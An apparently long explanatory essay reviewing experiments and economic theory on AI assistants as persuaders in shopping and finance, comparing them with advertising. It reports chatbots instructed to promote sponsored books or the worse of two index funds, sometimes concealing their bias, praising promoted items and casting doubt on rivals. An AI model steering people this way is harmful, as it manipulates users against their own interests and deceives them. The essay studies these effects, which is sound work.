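Readers chose sponsored titles slightly more often when the titles appeared in a chat window than when they appeared on a search page, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They chose these titles much more often when the researchers told the assistant to sell them. A company that only replaces its search box with a chatbot may therefore gain little extra influence over what people choose.

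It is less clear how much the conversation itself contributed, because no group in the experiment read the assistant's sales talk next to ordinary search results. Some of the increase from 26.8% to 61.2% might have come from persuasive descriptions alone, which a shop could print on any web page. The search condition is also a weak stand-in for advertising in general, because it changed only where the sponsored titles appeared and gave readers no new reason to want them.

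The transcripts suggest how the models did it. They praised nearly all the sponsored titles in strong terms, often linked them to the reader's stated tastes, and wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored title than about an unsponsored one. They rarely made demonstrably false claims. They also raised doubts about the unsponsored titles or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted success better than praise did. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their tactics in response to each reader. But it points to an advantage over ordinary advertisers, who can seldom decide how a buyer hears about competing products.

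Most readers did not notice the assistant's bias. With open persuasion, only 22.3% reported any, though those who did were usually right about which titles the assistant had promoted. The detection accuracy in the table combines these two results. It is zero for readers who noticed nothing and, for the rest, the share of the titles they named that were sponsored. Concealment made the assistant less persuasive, but readers still chose sponsored titles about twice as often as chance would predict, and they noticed bias about as rarely as with placement alone.

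Disclosure made more readers notice the promotion, but more than half still chose a sponsored title. The drop of 5.7 percentage points in that share was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The researchers also ran the disclosure and concealment conditions about two weeks after the others, so those comparisons are slightly less reliable.

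After choosing a book, readers could keep it or swap it for $1. Readers in the persuasion conditions kept their books about as often as everyone else, which suggests that the assistant did not leave them with books they valued much less. But more than 60% of readers in every condition took the dollar, even though the books' average price was over $7, so few readers seem to have cared much about their choice. Salvi and colleagues concluded from the similar rates that the assistant had created genuine conviction, but that conclusion seems too strong.

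The researchers then told readers which titles were sponsored and let them decide again. In the chat persuasion condition, about 152 readers had kept their book, and 26 of them now took the dollar, while 5 readers switched the other way. With search placement, 10 of about 133 switched to the dollar and 5 switched back. Learning about the persuasion put some readers off, but most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. (A logistical problem meant that nobody received an eBook in the end, and the researchers paid out its price instead. They discovered this only after collecting the data, so it could not have affected anyone's choice.)

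A rough calculation puts these results on the same scale as those of Werner and colleagues. It assumes that some readers follow the assistant, taking whatever it promotes, and the rest choose as if at random. For 61.2% of readers to choose a sponsored title, about half must be following the assistant. The same calculation gives about a quarter for concealed persuasion and 3% for search placement. Half is well short of everyone, but it is much more than the two extra buyers in a hundred that a successful advertising campaign might win.

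### Promoting the worse of two funds

Because the sponsored books were a random selection, a reader who followed the assistant may have lost very little. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer. Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. What an investor eventually receives is

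R = (x − β)(1 − α) × G

where x is the amount invested each period, β is the fee on each purchase, α is the share that the provider takes at the end, and G depends only on how the index performs.

Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units, the part before G is 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 with B, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone investing 45 units, A is better, at 39.13 against 37.83. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Since G is the same for both providers, neither a taste for risk nor a different view of the market could justify choosing the worse one.

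Investors then chose a provider alone, with advice from a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, or with advice from another person. The adviser promoted a provider picked at random. One version of the chatbot appeared neutral. The other appeared to come from the investor's bank, with a notice that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting, and investors knew that a bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it.

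| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The chatbot could therefore help or harm investors a lot, depending on its instructions. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to find the better provider, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time.

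The last column gives the net share of investors whose choice depended on which provider the adviser had to promote. This share was more than half for both chatbots, close to the rough estimate for readers in the chat persuasion condition. The chatbots moved investors more than the lay advisers did. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors received professional advice.

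Being likely to choose well alone did not protect people from a chatbot's bad advice. Investors for whom B was better chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice, but only about 48% of the time when a chatbot promoted A. Chatbots also swayed people who were likely to choose badly alone. Among investors for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose it without advice, perhaps because many looked for the lower percentage fee. When a chatbot promoted A, between 74% and 86% of them chose it.

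Long arguments weren't necessary either. Investors could send up to ten messages, but the most common number was one, so the chatbot usually didn't persuade them by wearing them down or answering a series of objections.

At the experiment's exchange rate, an investor who put in the maximum and chose the worse provider lost only about six pence on average, and might reasonably have decided that checking the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort. Greubel and colleagues point out that small fee differences can cost real savers a lot over 30 years, but their experiment does not show whether people would follow the chatbot as readily with a pension at stake.

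### Assistants without instructions to sell

All the chatbots that moved people so strongly had instructions to promote something. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, also tested ordinary assistants. They gave 265 people a budget of €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Each used either online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

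Zac and Gal report in the online magazine ProMarket that people in the experiment who used an assistant spent more than those who searched on their own. The increase was largest with the customised version, averaging more than €1. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, the assistant suggested spending a little more on something that would last longer and might save money in the long run. But the more expensive purchases had no better ratings from Amazon's users.

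The participants who used assistants reported less trust than those who used search and found the task harder, so greater trust or enjoyment doesn't explain why they spent more. Zac and Gal think spending rose partly because the assistants directed people towards well-known brands, while Amazon's search gives more prominence to bestselling items. If they are right, an assistant can change what people buy even when nobody has told it to sell.

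This is the only one of the experiments in which people bought ordinary products with money they could otherwise have kept, so it is valuable despite being small. The finding about quality is weaker, because buyers often rate an item according to what they paid for it. A €6 shirt and a €12 shirt can both earn four and a half stars even if the second is better made. The customers may have paid extra for nothing, or for something that the ratings don't measure.

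### Comparing advertisements with assistants

Doubling a brand's television advertising raises its sales by about 1%, while an assistant instructed to sell raised the share of readers choosing a sponsored book from about one in five to three in five. These results don't show that assistants are dozens of times more powerful than advertisements, because one measures the change in a brand's sales and the other the change in how many readers chose a sponsored book.

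The television estimates describe what happens when a familiar brand advertises somewhat more or less than usual. Most people who see the advertisement already know the product, and many have no plans to buy anything of the kind. The experiments, by contrast, compare active persuasion with little or none, among people who have already agreed to choose something in the next few minutes. Almost any influence will look stronger in the experiments for these reasons.

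An assistant can also influence only the people who consult it, but even a small group of them could add more sales than a large increase in advertising. Suppose that 10 of every 100 runners buy a certain shoe. If the manufacturer doubled its television advertising and the median elasticity applied, the number would rise to about 10.1. Now suppose instead that 5 of the 100 ask an assistant that promotes the shoe, and half of those 5 follow its recommendation. The number would rise to about 12. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI assistance in December 2025, so 5 in 100 is plausible. It is doubtful, however, that half of them would follow the assistant when buying real shoes with their own money.

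Low stakes are one reason for doubt. People who would swap their book for a dollar, or who stood to lose six pence, had little reason to resist. Larger sums might make people more careful, but they might also make them rely more on the assistant, just as higher stakes increased conformity on the hard tasks in Baron's experiments. Choosing a pension is difficult, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

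The two kinds of study also differ in what the persuader was trying to do. Shapiro and colleagues measured advertising as firms practised it, including campaigns that achieved nothing. Most of the assistant experiments measured what a model can do when instructed to sell. They show what a provider could achieve if it chose to, but provide little evidence of how often assistants steer people today. In one respect they may understate the danger, because Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored titles at random, whereas a real seller could have the assistant promote a product only to the people most likely to want it.

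Each experiment also lasted a single session, so the results don't show whether readers who followed the assistant would do so again the next month. They might come to trust it more, or become warier after a few disappointing books. The television estimates include sales up to a year after an advertisement airs.

Perhaps the most important difference is that no rival seller could answer the assistant. The brands in the television study competed with other advertisements, shop displays and long-standing habits. Salvi and colleagues asked their readers not to look up the books online, and the investors who talked to a chatbot heard from no other adviser. These are sensible experimental designs, but they remove the competing voices on which Hayek's defence depends. None of the experiments let participants see what anyone else had chosen, so they also removed the example of fellow consumers,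 which Hayek expected to protect people who heard from only one producer.

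## What is lost when a buyer hears one assistant instead of many sellers?

In the experiments with assistants, buyers couldn't hear from rival sellers. At home, a runner can close the chat, visit a shop or ask a colleague. How much of Hayek's defence an assistant removes therefore depends on what hearing only "one voice" means. The phrase covers three claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

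At minimum, the buyer hears only one voice within a conversation. The assistant may mention four brands of shoe, but it describes all four itself, and no manufacturer can interrupt to correct it. Hayek's competing producers are absent only until the conversation ends. A door-to-door salesperson has the same advantage. Rivals get another chance if the buyer looks elsewhere before paying, but not if the buyer pays inside the chat. OpenAI has closed ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature, but according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026), a third of consumers prefer to complete purchases by linking a digital wallet directly to an AI platform.

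A broader claim is that one assistant has become a person's main source of advice. The runner asks it about shoes, dinner, insurance and holidays, and rarely hears about products from anyone else. Rivals then have no second chance, because the runner sees what they publish only through the assistant, if at all. This is close to Hayek's imagined case in which each consumer has one producer and only the example of fellow consumers protects the buyer.

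The broadest claim is that this example loses much of its value if the same assistant advises most of the population. The runner still sees what colleagues wear, but the assistant may have recommended it to them. This could happen even if everyone also heard plenty of other sources, as long as the assistant had swayed many people. It would not happen if each person relied on a single assistant, but those assistants varied from person to person and gave different advice.

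### When rivals bring out the truth

Hayek assumed that buyers are safer when producers try to sway them toward different choices, but hearing from two biased sellers might simply confuse a buyer. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between biased informants reveals everything a decision-maker needs to know. In its model, informants can hide facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

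A wary buyer may not need rival sellers to be well informed. Suppose buyers know that every shoe goes through a durability test. The maker of the most durable shoe publishes its result. The maker of the next most durable then has to publish too, or buyers will take its silence to mean that its shoe is worse than it is. The same reasoning applies down the ranking until only the maker of the worst shoe stays silent, and buyers can then tell that its shoe is the worst. But this works only if buyers know which tests exist and what the seller wants them to believe.

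Milgrom and Roberts found that adding competitors is not generally enough to inform less sophisticated buyers. If all running shoes wore out sooner than buyers expected, for example, no shoemaker would have a reason to mention it. Competition can help these buyers when the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica explain in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), buyers learn the whole truth if, whatever it is, at least one party wants them to know it.

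The fund choice in Greubel and colleagues' experiment fits this description, because one of the two providers would always gain from showing the investor the correct sum. If the chatbot promoted the worse fund, a rival chatbot would have had a strong reason to point out the mistake, and the investor could have checked the rival's arithmetic.

### Two drug companies that say nothing

Fewer competing sellers does not always mean less information, as an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows. Two companies each sell a drug. For any consumer, each drug independently has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better for them. The other half are cautious and buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing.

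| What consumers learn | Share who buy drug 1 | Share who buy drug 2 | Total | Share who get a highly effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 10% |
| How well drug 2 works | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 28% |
| How well both drugs work | 17/50 | 17/50 | 17/25 | 36% |

If neither company reveals its results, the cautious half of consumers buy nothing and the other half split evenly, so each company sells to a quarter of all consumers. If only company 2 reveals its results, it sells to the fifth of consumers for whom its drug works well. The other four fifths learn that drug 2 isn't highly effective for them, and the half of them who always buy something take drug 1, so company 1 sells to 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5 of all consumers.

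If both companies reveal their results, the consumers who always buy still split evenly. Each cautious consumer buys if at least one drug works well for them, which happens with probability 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25. These consumers add 9/100 to each company's quarter, bringing each to 17/50.

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent. If company 2 is silent, company 1 sells to 1/4 of consumers by staying silent and to 1/5 by revealing. If company 2 reveals, the figures are 2/5 and 17/50. A merged company would care about total sales, which are highest when consumers know everything. In this market, blocking the merger would leave consumers less informed, and only 10% of them would get a highly effective drug instead of 36%.

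The same numbers show how a single adviser could inform people better than competing sellers do, although an assistant isn't a merged drug company. An assistant that earned equal commissions on both drugs would reveal everything. Even one that worked only for company 1 would reveal how well drug 2 works and keep quiet about drug 1, and 28% of consumers would get a highly effective drug. This assumes the assistant must decide whether to report drug 2's results before it knows them. If it could see the results first and report only the failures, it would be much less useful, at least to people who didn't notice the pattern.

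The companies stay silent because each can provide information only about its own drug. If each could also reveal how well its rival's drug works, each would gain by doing so, and consumers could learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each seller, whatever the others disclose, can on its own bring buyers to any better-informed state that all the sellers could produce together. If it holds, competition never leaves buyers with strictly less information than collusion would, whatever the sellers' interests are. If it fails, some combination of interests will leave buyers less informed under competition than under collusion.

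Gentzkow and Kamenica's slides on *Competition in persuasion* explain why with a simple game in which each player adds a number to a shared total. If a higher total would be better for the players as a group, at least one player must gain from it and can add the difference alone.

Real markets will often fail to meet this condition. A shoemaker, for example, usually knows far more about its own shoes than about anyone else's. The condition also fails when no seller has enough evidence to settle a question alone. In another example, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and would gain from research into the safety of those ingredients, while its rival gains a little from the public's doubts. Their combined profit would be highest if both did the research, but when they compete, only the first does. Even where the condition holds, competing sellers may reveal different facts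 than colluding sellers would, and those facts may be less useful to a particular buyer.

### Why an extra source can make others quieter

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that disclosure is free. In practice, companies pay to prepare evidence and have lawyers check it, and publishing it may help their rivals. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study several biased parties with independent evidence that they can hide but not falsify. When disclosure is costly, adding another party tends to make the others disclose less.

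Suppose a shoemaker has evidence that would convince a buyer that a shoe has a 62% chance of suiting her. Without it, she would put the chance at 50%. Disclosure would raise her estimate by 12 percentage points and cost the maker the equivalent of 10, so the maker discloses. Now suppose an independent reviewer may also advise her. The maker believes its own evidence, so even without disclosure it expects the review, on average, to raise her estimate towards 62%, perhaps to 56%. Disclosing would then gain only 6 points for the same cost, so the maker stays silent.

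The buyer gains a review but loses the maker's evidence, and Kartik and colleagues show that she can end up worse off, even if the two sources want her to believe opposite things. Their result applies to any decision-maker, such as a judge or an investor, but it depends on disclosure being costly. If disclosure is free, each source reveals as much as it would alone, so adding a source always helps the decision-maker. If hiding evidence is costly, perhaps because the law punishes it, each source reveals more when there are others.

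Kartik and colleagues point out that free access to a limited amount of information from any source, not only another seller, can leave a decision-maker worse off, because a party that pays to disclose will then disclose less. For example, a shoemaker might publish fewer test results if it expected assistants to summarise customer reviews for everyone.

### An assistant that filters the other sources

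In these models, a buyer can lose rival sellers without losing information. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the worst a seller can do is provide no information, and that no seller can obscure what the others reveal. A company that rents a billboard, for example, can't take down the one across the street. This assumption fits assistants badly.

An assistant can do something close to that within a conversation. It chooses which sources to use, what to repeat from them and how to word it. If a shoemaker publishes an excellent test result, the runner may never hear about it, or may hear only a brief, flat mention between warmer descriptions of another shoe. The assistants that Salvi and colleagues instructed to sell treated unsponsored books in much the same way. More sellers would not solve this if they all had to reach the runner through the same summary. Even if every shoemaker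 could test every shoe, the guarantee that competition does no harm would no longer apply.

Some filtering happens without any intention to steer the buyer:

- An assistant doesn't always look for current information. MediaPost reports an analysis by the marketing software company Semrush, which found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search enabled had varied between 15% and 66.3%. Without a search, the assistant generally relies on what its model learned in training, so a test result published last week can't affect the answer.
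- Sellers sometimes keep assistants out. Amazon has blocked ChatGPT's web crawlers, according to PYMNTS, which may make some of its listings and reviews less visible to people who shop through ChatGPT.
- Buyers can't always see where the advice came from. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Tripadvisor accounts for 61% of the travel sources that AI platforms use but only 21% of their citations.

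Older ways of shopping also fall short of the model's assumption that buyers process all the available information without time or effort. Shops decide which brands go at eye level, and search engines decide which results go on the first page. Nobody has time to read everything that shoemakers publish, so buyers already miss some of what sellers say. An assistant that read it all and reported it fairly would bring buyers closer to the model's ideal. But a runner who reads only the assistant's summary can't easily tell whether it is fair. A search page at least shows titles and a few words from several sources that the runner can open.

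### How many assistants people use

A buyer who asks a second assistant or reads the sources directly can catch some of what the first left out. Surveys of how many assistants people use seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count different things.

For *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, Kaye (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the previous week. The survey was done for the AI company Inflection. The median number of chatbots they used every day was one. On average, they used or had once regularly used 4.2, counting Apple's Siri, and Kaye takes this average as a sign of a healthy ecosystem. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, the average respondent used about two of the seven assistants for which it gives figures.

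The data company Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) used a stricter measure, counting only the chatbot apps that Americans opened at least five times in a month. It found that 86% of users had one such app, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) similarly concludes that many people casually try several assistants but fewer rely on more than one.

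Apptopia's figure probably overstates how much people depend on one assistant, because it misses anyone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Gemini in a browser. Five times a month is also a high threshold for shopping, since a person who asks a second assistant only before buying a car or a mattress still gets a second opinion when it matters most. PYMNTS found that 60% of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini. If both figures describe the same group, at least 17% use both, though not necessarily for the same purchase.

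Most people who use assistants also use search engines. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* puts the overlap between users of ChatGPT and Google at 95%. Among young American adults and teenagers who use AI every month, 83.7% use a search engine at least once a day. But someone who turns to Google to check an assistant's advice may find an AI summary at the top of the page. Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, found that 39.4% of Google's desktop searches produced one in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025. The summary does come from a different provider, though, and appears with links to other sites.

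These figures show that a typical user also hears about products from sources other than the assistant. They cover which sources people could check, but not how often people check a particular recommendation before they buy.

### Hearing an opposing chatbot

Few experiments have tested what happens when chatbots disagree with people, and the closest study concerns opinions, not purchases. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion of a social issue, then had that discussion with another person. The chatbot always opposed the views of some participants, always supported the views of others, and gave the rest both sides. Those who had faced the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others did, even though they tended to trust it less.

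If buying works the same way, a rival could influence a buyer who neither likes nor trusts it. But the sample was small, and each participant interacted with only one chatbot, so nobody had to judge between two. Song and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people tended to conform when several chatbots presented similar arguments. A runner who gets the same answer from three assistants may feel much surer of it, but the added confidence is justified only if their answers rest on different reasons.

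There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which two AI sellers compete for the same buyer. A good one could have investors talk to a chatbot from each of two index fund providers, then test whether they choose the better fund more often than people without advice. The theory of opposed interests suggests that they would, because the chatbot selling the better fund could always prove its case with a short calculation. But investors might give up on judging between two confident chatbots and choose the fund whose chatbot sounded friendlier. Most products would be a harder test than index funds, because no calculation shows which novel or shoe is better.

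### When other buyers have asked the same assistant

Buyers learn from one another by seeing what others choose and hearing how it turned out. The choices are useful evidence mainly when people make them independently.

Suppose one of two shoes is better, and each of a runner's eleven colleagues has a 60% chance of picking it. If they choose independently and the runner copies the majority, the runner gets the better shoe about 75% of the time. If all eleven instead follow an assistant that is also right 60% of the time, the runner gets the better shoe only 60% of the time, the same as from copying a single colleague. If five follow the assistant and the other six choose independently, the figure is about 62%, so copying the majority loses nearly all its benefit even when most of the colleagues decide for themselves.

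People who share an adviser don't necessarily choose worse. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the runner would do better by copying colleagues who all followed it than by copying eleven independent amateurs. But when the assistant is wrong or its provider is promoting a shoe, the colleagues' choices seem to confirm the bad advice. The assistant may also recommend different shoes to different people, so what they wear won't always show that they share a source. Its recommendations could still lean the same way, for example towards well-known brands, as Zac and Gal thought had happened in their experiment.

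How far this has gone depends partly on how many people use the same assistant. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives figures from the analytics company Similarweb for visits through web browsers. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) describes a much more concentrated market, based on a count by the marketing agency Graphite that also included apps. A Russian news report, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), gives the shares of ChatGPT's rivals in Graphite's count.

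| What the researchers counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits worldwide (Similarweb) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Browser and app visits to six assistants (Graphite) | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Prompts from an opt-in panel (Comscore) | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Users worldwide (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |

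The differences are large, especially for Gemini, and none of the figures is specific to shopping, but they give a rough idea of how often two people consult the same assistant. Two visits picked at random have about a 39% chance of being to the same assistant in Similarweb's count, and about a 67% chance in Graphite's.

Many people don't consult any assistant. As of February 2026, 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT at least once, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The share was 61% among those under 30 and 19% among those 65 and over. Many of those users have presumably never asked it what to buy. For now, most runners probably have colleagues who chose their shoes without ChatGPT, though a young runner with young colleagues may have fewer.

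ChatGPT's share of browser visits was 71.8% in October 2025, so on that measure users have been spreading out across assistants, but the advice they get may not have become more varied. Digiday quotes Michael King, who runs a marketing agency, as saying that what gets a website cited is largely the same across assistants. If so, a company that learns to make its shoes prominent in ChatGPT's answers may also make them prominent in Gemini's and Claude's. Two colleagues who used different assistants could then choose the same shoe for the same reason.

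Shared advice does less damage to what people learn from experience. A colleague who gets blisters from a shoe will complain about it no matter who recommended it. But if everyone at work wears the same shoe, the runner can't learn from them which other shoe would have been better.

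## Does fitting the argument to one person make it more persuasive?

An assistant can tailor its argument to one buyer, whereas everyone who sees an advertisement gets the same argument. Many people worry about this tailoring, which involves several abilities. The experiments suggest that some of these matter much more for persuasion than others.

Suppose Ana's washing machine has broken down and she asks an assistant which one to buy. The assistant can do four things that an advertisement can't:

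- It can learn what she needs. Ana mentions that her flat has thin walls and that she does her washing at night, so the assistant suggests a quiet machine.
- It can answer an objection. Ana says that the quiet machine costs £90 more than the one her sister has. The assistant replies that a worn bearing in her sister's machine would mean buying a whole new drum.
- It can supply more facts on demand. Ana asks how loud the spin cycle is and how long the guarantee lasts, and gets both figures at once.
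- It can use a stored profile. Ana asked about her son's eczema in the spring. She doesn't bring it up now, but the assistant adds that this machine has an extra rinse cycle, which leaves less detergent in the clothes.

A good salesperson could ask about the flat, defend the price and look up the guarantee. Only the remark about rinsing is personalisation in the strict sense, because it relies on something the assistant knew about Ana before the conversation began.

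Most of the relevant experiments are about political opinions or conspiracy theories, so they can show how a conversation persuades people but not how much more people would buy because of it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the three experiments about political opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for up to ten turns, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

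The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, told to rely on information. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could earn up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten proposals and got about eight hours of paid research time.

| Persuader | Background | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
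| Laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
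| AI | Six models | About 13 points |

These effects were immediate, and most had faded when the researchers contacted people again months later. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they became only slightly more persuasive, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

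The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The slower AI still had the same knowledge and could respond to what the person had just said, but these abilities weren't enough to put it ahead of a well-prepared human. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

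Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of checkable factual claims it could make. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slower one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, but the experiment that slowed the AI down also supports their explanation.

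The researchers can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. If that is the reason, making more claims can partly replace personalisation. An assistant that gives Ana 37 facts about a washing machine doesn't need to know that noise worries her, because at least one will probably be about noise.

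In the fourth experiment, participants talked by text either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

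That is a large difference for a cause that the firm knew well. But canvassers may do better face to face, and people probably give away a £1 bonus more readily than £400 of their own savings. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, but the researchers didn't compare this with other approaches, so the result doesn't show that facts produced the extra giving.

### What a stored profile adds

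In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation directly, again on political opinions. Their three experiments, later published in *Science*, involved 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. In some conversations, the model received the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Later experiments added nine details about the person, such as age, education and party.

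On average, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made a much bigger difference. The effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

Fitting an argument to a person could still make it more persuasive. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model without a profile could still find out what the person thought. The experiments measured how much a profile adds to a conversation. It might add more to an advertisement, because the advertiser can't ask the person what they think.

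An earlier experiment by two of the researchers behind the eBook study seemed to find a larger role for personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them, but GPT-4 without the facts did not clearly beat humans.

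Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported that personal data had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. They still estimate that personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 49%, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 128%. GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't rely on a large number of facts, and picking the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one.

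Studies of written messages disagree too:

- Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages fitted to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than general messages did.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, described an experiment in which fitting political messages to people's demographics added nothing, but they warned against concluding that personalisation can't work.
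- In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more donations than general ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals fitted to the wrong person did worse than general ones in both.

Mistakes of this kind could easily happen with a stored profile. If Ana had asked about eczema for a neighbour, the remark about rinsing would be irrelevant and might put her off.

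Evidence from consumer advertising is limited. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by AI with advertisements by human experts. When the AI fitted its advertisements to viewers' personalities, only 51.1% of viewers preferred them. When the advertisements used general appeals, such as scarcity or expert authority, 59.1% preferred the AI's. This suggests that AI's advantage over human copywriters doesn't come from personalisation. The study doesn't show whether a personalised advertisement works better than a general one, and people don't always buy the products in advertisements they like.

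In the political experiments, the researchers chose the model's position in advance. An assistant recommending products can use a profile to choose what to promote as well as how to promote it. If Ana's profile shows that she has a child with eczema, the assistant can pick a machine she is likely to accept, and may then need little argument. A profile could therefore matter more in shopping than these results suggest.

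### The right facts or more facts?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of a persuasive conversation are necessary. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, asked them to explain why, and had GPT-4 argue against the belief. Different groups had versions of the conversation with one feature changed.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
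|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 points |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI turned to analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, which had much less effect. But these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect, so the other changes may have had smaller effects that the researchers missed.

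A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the person's own belief. The message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political opinions, conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The message therefore had about 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5.

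Answering objections and supplying further facts seem to help, but most of the persuasive effect occurs without them. Conversations may also be more persuasive partly because they are longer, since seven turns can hold much more information than 200 words. This fits the index-fund experiment, in which investors most often sent the chatbot just one message.

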